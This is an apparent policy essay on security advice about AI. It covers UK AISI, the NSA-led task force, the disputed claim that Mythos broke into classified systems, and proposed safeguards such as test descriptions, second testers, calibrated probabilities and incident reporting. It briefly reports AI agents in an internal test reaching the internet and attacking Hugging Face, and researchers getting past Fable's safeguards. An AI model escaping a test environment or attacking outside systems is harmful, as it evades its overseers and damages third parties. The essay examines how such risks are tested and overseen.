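Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) sits in a civilian ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The Associated Press puts the American centre's budget at about one-eighth of the British institute's, which implies roughly $80 million a year for UK AISI. The American economy is about eight times as large as Britain's, so Britain spends about 60 times as much relative to GDP. This comparison overstates the gap because it leaves out the NSA, which also tests models but keeps its budget for that work secret.

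The institute has also moved closer to security work. It was founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and in February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed it the AI Security Institute. He said it would concentrate on weapons, cyber attacks and crime, set up a team on criminal misuse with the Home Office (the interior ministry), and stop working on bias and freedom of speech. A civilian minister can therefore narrow what testers examine without putting an intelligence chief in charge.

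The institute still publishes test results for named models, explains the weaknesses in its own estimates and gives away the software it uses to run many of its tests. It also still studies subjects that a cyber agency would probably ignore, such as political persuasion and people's emotional reliance on chatbots. Yet it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and the head of GCHQ sat on the advisory board of the task force it grew out of. Its example shows that testers can share information with security agencies and still publish much of their work.

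But no statute protects this arrangement. UK AISI is part of a government department, and a minister could tell it to stop publishing, as American officials reportedly told their own testers. It also depends on developers, most of them American, for access to unreleased models, and it lost access to Mythos when the US government restricted that model in June.

### What security leadership offers

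Clayton oversees the agencies that study what foreign governments and terrorists are planning, so he can draw on information that civilian testers do not have. CAISSI can measure whether a model finds software flaws, but it cannot tell a president which hostile group is trying to use the model.

The government also needs somebody to coordinate its advice. It is still unclear which testers, if any, officials consulted before they restricted Anthropic's models in June. A single chair who can make the NSA, the Treasury and the Commerce Department compare their evidence before the president acts could prevent another decision like that.

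CAISSI was a small office several levels below President Trump, and some people told the Associated Press that moving closer to him could bring it more attention and money. Gold (2026) reported in *The national intelligence chief steering AI* that Clayton had received mostly positive reviews in Washington by mid-October.

Some secrecy is also necessary. A detailed account of how a model breaks into power stations would help attackers, and companies may speak more freely to officials who can keep a secret. The former intelligence officer who wrote about the Five Eyes warning in The Cipher Brief argued that developers, operators and security agencies need to talk early and honestly about the most dangerous abilities, because most critical infrastructure is privately owned.

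### Questions and reasons that could disappear

Amos Toh, a lawyer at the Brennan Center for Justice, told the Associated Press that treating model safety as a national security matter overshadows the risks to consumers, privacy and civil rights. The June order supports his complaint because it selects which models to cover solely by their hacking ability. The task force supports it less well, since one of its vice-chairs runs a consumer protection agency and the group plans a committee on law enforcement and consumer protection. Its final recommendations will show whether it addressed these subjects in any depth.

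Some important failures have little to do with hostile states or criminals. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher, gave the example of an agent that books a flight. A tester who checks only the final booking may miss a serious mistake the agent made along the way. Finding it requires examining every step. Kapoor said there was still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Developing one is ordinary work for a standards institute, but an agency looking for dangerous hackers has less reason to do it.

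Publication also lets outsiders correct mistakes. Critics of CAISI's 2025 report on DeepSeek could see which models it had compared and how many tests it had run. If the NSA sets its threshold too low, a company may lose months of business without learning why, and if the threshold is too high, a dangerous model may pass and nobody outside will notice until somebody misuses it. Toh thought that decisions of such public importance should be "explained and rationalized in the public eye".

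Clayton's two jobs may cause a more basic problem. His office's own rules require intelligence analysis to be independent of political considerations, while his task force has to recommend policy to a president who has ruled out federal regulation of AI. If the evidence supported strict new laws, he would have to present it fairly and also propose something the president would accept. The British inquiries into Iraq criticised the same combination in the 2002 dossier, although the British government needed a frightening assessment to support its policy, whereas a reassuring one would make Trump's AI policy easier to defend.

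## Safeguards for security advice on AI

Many safeguards that could improve security advice on AI take little effort, because they only require people to write down what they already know, such as how they ran a test. Others take longer and need outsiders who can see secret evidence. Few safeguards of either kind have strong experimental support, and a technique that intelligence agencies have taught their analysts for years did poorly when researchers tested it.

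### Describing the test

"The model broke in" can describe very different results. The testers may have placed the model inside the network or made it start from the open internet. An expert may have steered it, and it may have needed one attempt or fifty. A model that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts has about a 92% chance (1 − 0.95⁵⁰) of breaking in at least once in 50 attempts.

A finding should therefore state the model's starting access, its tools and human help, the defences it faced, and the number of attempts and successes. UK AISI published these details for Mythos Preview, so readers could see that the model completed the simulated attack in three of ten attempts on a network without active defenders. They could also see that this result is imprecise, since three successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. These details take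 only a few lines to report, though an agency may not want to reveal what access it gave a model to its own networks.

Testers should also try the same task with tools that attackers already have. In June 2026, the American government restricted Fable after a demonstration. Anthropic said other public models could produce the same results without any bypass, which officials could probably have checked in an afternoon.

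### A second tester

A second body can catch mistakes that the first cannot see in its own work. Suppose officials think there is a 20% chance that a new model can take over a well-defended network. Their test detects this ability 90% of the time when the model has it, and wrongly reports it 10% of the time when the model does not. After a positive result, the probability is

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 69%

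A second positive result from an independent test raises the probability to about 95%. But if the second team uses the same faulty scoring program as the first, its result adds very little evidence.

The second team also needs access to the model. *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency's deputy director did not say which companies had joined the government's voluntary testing programme. If the NSA has access to models that no other tester can examine, nobody can repeat its work. UK AISI is an obvious candidate for second tester, but its access depends on American permission. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Mythos AI Cracked 'Almost All' US Classified Systems in Hours* reported that the June order ended allied government agencies' access to the newest models without warning.

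The two governments could agree in advance that recognised testers keep their access during a dispute. This would create some extra work for developers and increase the risk of leaks, because more people would handle an unreleased model.

### Declaring interests

Amazon was an investor in Anthropic when it reported the problem with Fable, and the NSA uses some of the models it assesses. Declaring such interests takes one sentence, but it may not protect the reader much.

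In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore asked people to estimate the value of coins in a jar, with suggestions from advisers who had seen the jar more closely. Advisers who earned more if the estimates were too high suggested higher values, and suggested even higher ones when they had to disclose this interest. The people they advised allowed for some of the bias, but not enough.

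A minister is also likely to misjudge how much to adjust for a declared interest, because she can't know how far it has affected a finding. The declaration is more useful for choosing which findings to send to a second tester.

### Putting the worst case beside the most likely one

An assessment should put the most likely case next to the worst one and give a probability for each.

Probability estimates also have to be consistent with one another. *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* (Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami, 2018) describes two earlier experiments in which students estimated the chance of terrorism. When students judged attacks by al-Qaeda and attacks by anybody else separately, the two probabilities added up to an average of 2.4 times the estimate for terrorism as a whole. A briefing that goes through hackers, terrorists and runaway AI agents one by one could have the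 same effect on a minister. The analyst can guard against this by also estimating the chance that at least one of these threats will occur, then reconciling the separate estimates with that figure.

Directive 203 already requires American intelligence analysts to explain their uncertainty and to state probability separately from confidence. Governments could apply the same rules to every document they use to justify restricting a model, including those from civilian testers and economic ministries. Those documents should also address capability and intent in separate sentences.

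A dissent should appear next to the judgement it disputes. In the 2002 estimate on Iraq, the State Department's doubts about the African uranium claim were 60 pages away from it. A useful dissent on AI would also include what the dissenters expect to happen instead, so that somebody can check later. Recording dissent makes the document longer, and a dissenting agency may have its own interests, as the American armed services did in 1960.

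### Do structured techniques help?

After the September 2001 attacks and the errors over Iraq, Congress required American intelligence agencies to use "structured analytic techniques", which are set procedures for thinking through a problem. One of the best known is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst lists the possible explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then scores how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation, from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). She adds up only the negative scores and favours the explanation with the least evidence against it.

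The table is meant to stop analysts from collecting support for a favourite theory. For Iraq's aluminium tubes, it would have listed "rockets" beside "centrifuges" and shown that much of the evidence fitted both.

But ignoring the positive scores can produce strange results. In an example from Mandel and colleagues, explanation A has four scores of 2 and one of −2, while explanation B has three zeros, one score of 1 and one of −1. The method ranks B higher, although there is much more evidence for A.

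In *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested the technique on 50 British intelligence analysts. They randomly chose half to train in the technique for half a day and then use it, and let the rest work as they liked. Each analyst read about a man captured in an invented country and had to decide which of four tribes he belonged to. The task gave the size of each tribe, 12 facts about the man, such as the language he spoke, and the share of each tribe for which each fact was true. The correct answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

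| | Trained in the technique | Untrained |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the correct tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Took account of the tribes' sizes | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Considered which evidence was most informative | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Checked how far the answer depended on assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own working | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |

The trained analysts were more thorough in some ways but no more accurate. They also tended to ignore the sizes of the tribes, which the technique has no step for considering. Only five followed the rule of counting only the evidence against each tribe. Most of the others combined the evidence for and against, which is arguably more sensible.

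This is weaker evidence against the technique than it may seem. With 25 people in each group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only a very large benefit, such as a rise from 33% correct to about 70%. The analysts averaged 14 months' experience. The task also listed all four possibilities, and nearly everyone noticed them, so it could not test whether the technique helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Dhami and colleagues reply that a tidy puzzle should have suited the technique better than real intelligence work does. That is a fair answer about weighing evidence, but it doesn't settle whether the technique helps analysts find alternatives.

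RAND, an American research organisation, found some evidence that structured techniques widen the range of possibilities analysts consider. In the small sample of papers examined for *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, those that used the techniques covered more potential outcomes than the others. However, better analysts may have been more willing to use the techniques, and a longer list of outcomes is not necessarily more accurate. RAND recommended controlled experiments.

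*Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, a later experimental paper, suggests that the table may work better with the explanations in rows. Devil's advocacy, in which somebody has to argue against the group's view, has more experimental support.

Mathematical adjustments improved the British analysts' estimates far more than the technique did. Mandel and colleagues examined the probabilities that the same 50 people had given and found that the untrained group was slightly more accurate. The researchers then adjusted each analyst's figures to obey the rules of probability and averaged the results across analysts, which cut the average error by 61%.

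An agency could average its analysts' AI estimates with almost no extra effort, provided they write down numbers before discussing them. Averaging might help less on real questions, where analysts share mistaken assumptions that it cannot remove. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026), in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft*, argue for using structured techniques and forecasting methods together. This seems sensible for AI, since analysts can use structured techniques to list the possibilities and forecasting methods to estimate their probabilities.

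### Keeping the caveats attached

Before a government restricts a model, it should give the developer a written finding of what the model did and why that is dangerous. Anthropic received an order without these details and had to guess which report to answer. Officials who have the evidence can write the finding in an hour or two, and those who cannot write it may not be ready to act. A developer might use the details to hide a problem, but it usually also needs them to fix the problem.

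People who repeat a finding are more likely to include its caveat when both are in the same sentence. "The model took over the network in three of ten attempts, after we had given it access" is hard to quote misleadingly. If the access is mentioned two paragraphs later, most reporters will leave it out.

Somebody also has to correct distortions quickly. The American official's account of the Mythos tests came 12 days after Warner's statement, and the NSA still declined to comment, according to the Associated Press. IBTimes UK reports that Mike Belshe, who runs a cryptocurrency company, was among those who publicly rejected the claim that the NSA had confirmed a breach.

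A named official with authority to correct both exaggeration and false reassurance could do this job. Britain has a similar arrangement for statistics. In September 2017, Sir David Norgrove, the chair of the UK Statistics Authority, publicly told Boris Johnson, then foreign secretary, that he had misused official figures by claiming Britain would regain control of £350 million a week after leaving the European Union. The correction was prompt and clear, but a year later 42% of people who had heard the claim still believed it, according to a poll by King's College London and Ipsos MORI.

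Sofia Rubinson of NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources, told Straight Arrow that clarifications like the one about Mythos rarely spread as widely as the original claim. Writing the first sentence well is therefore much better than correcting it later, though a correction can still reach ministers and other officials who have to act on the claim.

### A scientific view in public

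Ministers can compare a secret briefing with scientists' public assessments. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the Bletchley Park summit, brings together about a hundred experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts, whose remit excludes military AI. Both rely mainly on published evidence, so outsiders can check their reasoning.

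If a briefing is much more alarming than the scientists' report, a minister can ask what evidence explains the difference. The agency may have intercepted messages that the scientists have not seen, or it may be describing a worst case. The House of Lords Library made a similar comparison in January 2026, when it set expert opinion beside a peer's partial quotation from MI5.

These bodies are too slow to assess a particular model before newer ones replace it. They also have ties to governments. For example, the secretariat of the International AI Safety Report is based in UK AISI.

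Technical experts can estimate a risk, but somebody else has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, take this distinction from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who developed methods of risk analysis for nuclear power during the Cold War. Starr thought that in a democracy, society's representatives should choose the acceptable level. He suggested an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people, a number that anybody could dispute.

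Khlaaf and Myers West apply this mainly to AI companies and safety organisations, which they accuse of using talk of an arms race to weaken safety standards for military AI. Their point also bears on the NSA's director, who sets the threshold for a "covered frontier model" in secret. Elected politicians could define the kind of harm that matters and let the NSA measure whether a model could cause it. Politicians would take longer to agree, and if the limit were published, a developer could try to keep its models just below it.

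### Outsiders with clearance

When a claim rests on evidence that the government cannot publish, the best check is an independent reviewer with security clearance. In 2013, American officials said that surveillance programmes, including the NSA's bulk collection of phone records, had helped to disrupt dozens of terrorist plots. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent government body, examined the classified cases involving phone records. It reported in January 2014 that it had found no case involving a threat to the United States in which the phone records programme had made a concrete difference to the outcome of an investigation.

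Reviewers like these could examine the NSA's tests of AI models and publish a conclusion without the technical details. They would need months, staff who understand AI, and protection from the people they review. In January 2025, President Trump removed the board's Democratic members, which left it without a quorum.

Legislators can question officials much sooner. In November 2026, after outages at airlines, banks, Microsoft and the NSA, Jay Clayton told a House committee that these were "not a coordinated or state-sponsored attack". According to CBS News' *"No indication" recent outages are related to coordinated cyberattacks, officials say*, when Representative Dan Goldman then pressed him about the NSA, Clayton answered, "We have no indication that they have come from external threat actors." This claim, which Goldman's question drew out within minutes, is weaker because investigators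 may have no sign of an attack even though one took place.

Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer wanted a red team of intelligence professionals to challenge the official explanation and report by 1 December, according to The Vanguard USA's *DNI Clayton* (2026). This would be a reasonable check if the team could also conclude that the explanation was right. Team B showed the risk of officials choosing outsiders to argue for only one answer.

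Oversight also carries risks. A senator turned Rudd's private briefing about Mythos into one alarming sentence. Committees could reduce this risk by asking agencies for an agreed public version of any finding that members are likely to mention publicly.

### An expiry date

An emergency restriction should end on a fixed date unless officials justify it again. The developer may fix the model, or further review may weaken the case for the restriction. No public account mentions an expiry date for the June 2026 order, which ended after 18 days of negotiation. A two-week limit would have required officials to decide by a set date whether the bypass was still dangerous.

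An expiry date does little if renewal is routine. President Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and it was still in force in 2025 because presidents had renewed it every year. Renewing an AI restriction should therefore require new written evidence and, preferably, the agreement of someone who did not issue the original order. A company might stall, hoping a restriction will lapse, which is a reason to let officials renew it when the company has done nothing.

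### Incident reports and public scores

Advisers on loss of control need more recorded accidents to reason from. Ortega (2025), in *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, proposes compulsory reporting modelled on American rules for aviation, nuclear power and dangerous biological research. Before releasing a frontier model, a developer would have to explain in writing why the model did not threaten national security. Any event that weakened this argument would count as an incident, even if it harmed nobody. The developer would have to report each incident to a government agency within 24 hours of discovering it. The agency could then investigate and require all relevant developers to improve their security.

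This definition would cover near misses, but Ortega applies it only to models that the public can already use. It would have missed the most important accident so far, because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were part of an internal test. Extending the duty to internal tests could have helped a good deal. If it had covered the near miss in late May, when an OpenAI team saw agents reaching the internet, the government would have received a report roughly six weeks before the attack. Under a 24-hour rule, a report on the attack itself would have been due on 21 July, a day after OpenAI connected its agents to it and five days after Hugging Face announced the break-in.

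The main risk is that companies will stop looking for accidents if reporting them leads to punishment. American aviation partly addresses this with a confidential reporting system run by NASA rather than by the regulator that can penalise pilots. A pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. An AI reporting body could work the same way, with heavy penalties for concealing an incident and light ones for admitting it.

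Agencies should also publish forecasts about AI with probabilities and deadlines, and score them afterwards. The Brier score rewards honesty. If an official who thinks that an attack has a 10% chance says so, his expected score is

0.1 × (0.9)² + 0.9 × (0.1)² = 0.09

If an analyst believes the probability of an event is 10% but says 30% to protect himself from blame, his expected Brier score rises from 0.09 to 0.13, and higher scores are worse. Brief training can reduce overconfidence a little, but a public record of forecasts would also counteract the fear of being blamed only for missed warnings.

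Some forecasts have to stay secret until the deadline. An agency could publish a digital fingerprint of a secret forecast, a short code calculated from its full text. When the forecast became public, anyone could recalculate the code to check that the wording hadn't changed. Agencies might still choose easy questions to protect their scores, so outsiders should choose some of the questions.

### The Mythos claim rewritten

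Warner said Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. The table shows what an analyst with only public information could have established after the American official spoke to the Associated Press in late June 2026.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What did Mythos do? | It found weaknesses in some highly sensitive government systems within hours, according to one unnamed official |
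| Did it break into them? | Warner says General Rudd told him that it did; the official said only that finding weaknesses in hours did not mean Mythos could exploit them in that time |
| Which systems, and how many? | Unknown |
| What access did it start with? | Unknown |
| What tools and human help did it have? | Unknown |
| How many attempts did it make? | Unknown |
| Were defenders trying to stop it? | Unknown |
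| Could other models have done the same? | Unknown for these systems; GPT-5.5 did as well as Mythos Preview in a British simulation |
| Has a second body repeated the test? | Not as far as is publicly known |
| Who had an interest? | Anthropic sells the model, the NSA uses it, and Warner was arguing for compulsory testing |
| Did anyone involved disagree? | Unknown |

The analyst could then write an assessment like this one. The probabilities are illustrative, and someone who had seen the results might choose others.

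In an authorised test, Mythos found weaknesses in some highly sensitive American government systems within hours. The testers or the model could probably use at least one of these weaknesses to get in. Mythos probably did not break into almost all the systems within hours without first receiving access to them. Confidence in these judgements is low because they depend on a senator's memory of a private briefing and on one unnamed official, and no written result is public. The test does not show whether any hostile state has a comparable model or intends to use one against these systems. In the most likely case, skilled attackers already inside a government network will find its weaknesses faster than before. In the worst plausible case, a hostile state will enter many classified systems before anybody notices, but public evidence is too thin to support a probability for this. The NSA's record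 of starting access, attempts and successful break-ins would change this assessment more than any other evidence.

Few people would repeat all of this at a hearing, but a senator could say, "In an authorised test, an AI model found weaknesses in some of our most sensitive systems within hours, and we need to know whether it could have broken in." This is still a strong argument for testing models before release, which Warner wanted.

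### Delay, secrecy and weaker warnings

The most serious objection is that checks take time while an attack may be coming. The expected loss from waiting depends on when the danger falls. Suppose a restriction would prevent an expected loss of 10 over the next 30 days but cause a loss of 4. If the danger is spread evenly, waiting a day adds an expected loss of about 0.3. If a day's checking has a one-in-five chance of showing that the restriction would prevent a loss of only 0.2, it avoids an expected loss of 1/5 × (4 − 0.2), or about 0.8, so officials should wait. But if nearly all the danger falls in the next two days, waiting a day adds an expected loss of about 5, so they should act first and check afterwards.

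Acting fast carries its own risks. According to The Vanguard USA, two unnamed people told Nextgov/FCW, an American trade publication, that most of the outages in November appeared to come from rushed efforts to repair software flaws with AI. In June, the Five Eyes agencies had recommended repairing flaws quickly. That may still have been good advice, but officials who urge speed should weigh the risk of such disruptions.

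The need for secrecy is a better reason to withhold some details than to withhold them all. An attacker would learn a lot from a list of unrepaired flaws but very little from knowing that a model made ten attempts from inside the network. An agency can publish a short version of a classified assessment without the technical details, as long as it keeps the same probabilities and caveats. The two American papers on Iraq went wrong partly because officials wrote them separately.

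Officials may also fear that nobody will act on a warning full of doubts. In *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020), Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden and colleagues found that giving a numerical range reduced people's trust in a figure and its source only slightly. A vague statement that the figure could be higher or lower reduced trust more. The experiments used topics such as unemployment and migration, so people may react differently to a threat. Even so, "a 5% to 10% chance of an attack this year" should be nearly as forceful as "an attack could come at any time", and it gives a minister a probability to weigh against the cost of a precaution.

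### A decision due within a day

In June 2026, the American government issued its order against Anthropic about a day after Amazon warned the Treasury Secretary. It could have applied most of the low-effort safeguards in that time.

| Safeguard | Practical within a day? |
|---|---|
| State how Amazon's researchers got past the safeguards and how often they succeeded | Yes, because they already knew |
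| Try the same requests on other public models | Yes, in a few hours |
| Ask the government testers who had examined Fable whether the bypass was unusual | Yes, by telephone |
| Declare interests, and record probability, confidence and dissent | Yes, on one page |
| Give Anthropic the finding in writing and ask for a reply | Yes, with a deadline of a few hours |
| Put an expiry date on the order | Yes, in one sentence |
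| Have a second body repeat the full test | Usually not, so officials should start it at once and read the result before renewing the order |
| Call in cleared reviewers or a scientific panel | No, but they can examine the decision afterwards |

If officials have only an hour, the expiry date matters most because it limits the damage from anything they had no time to check. They should also record what they did not know when they acted, or people may later assume the government had better evidence than it did.
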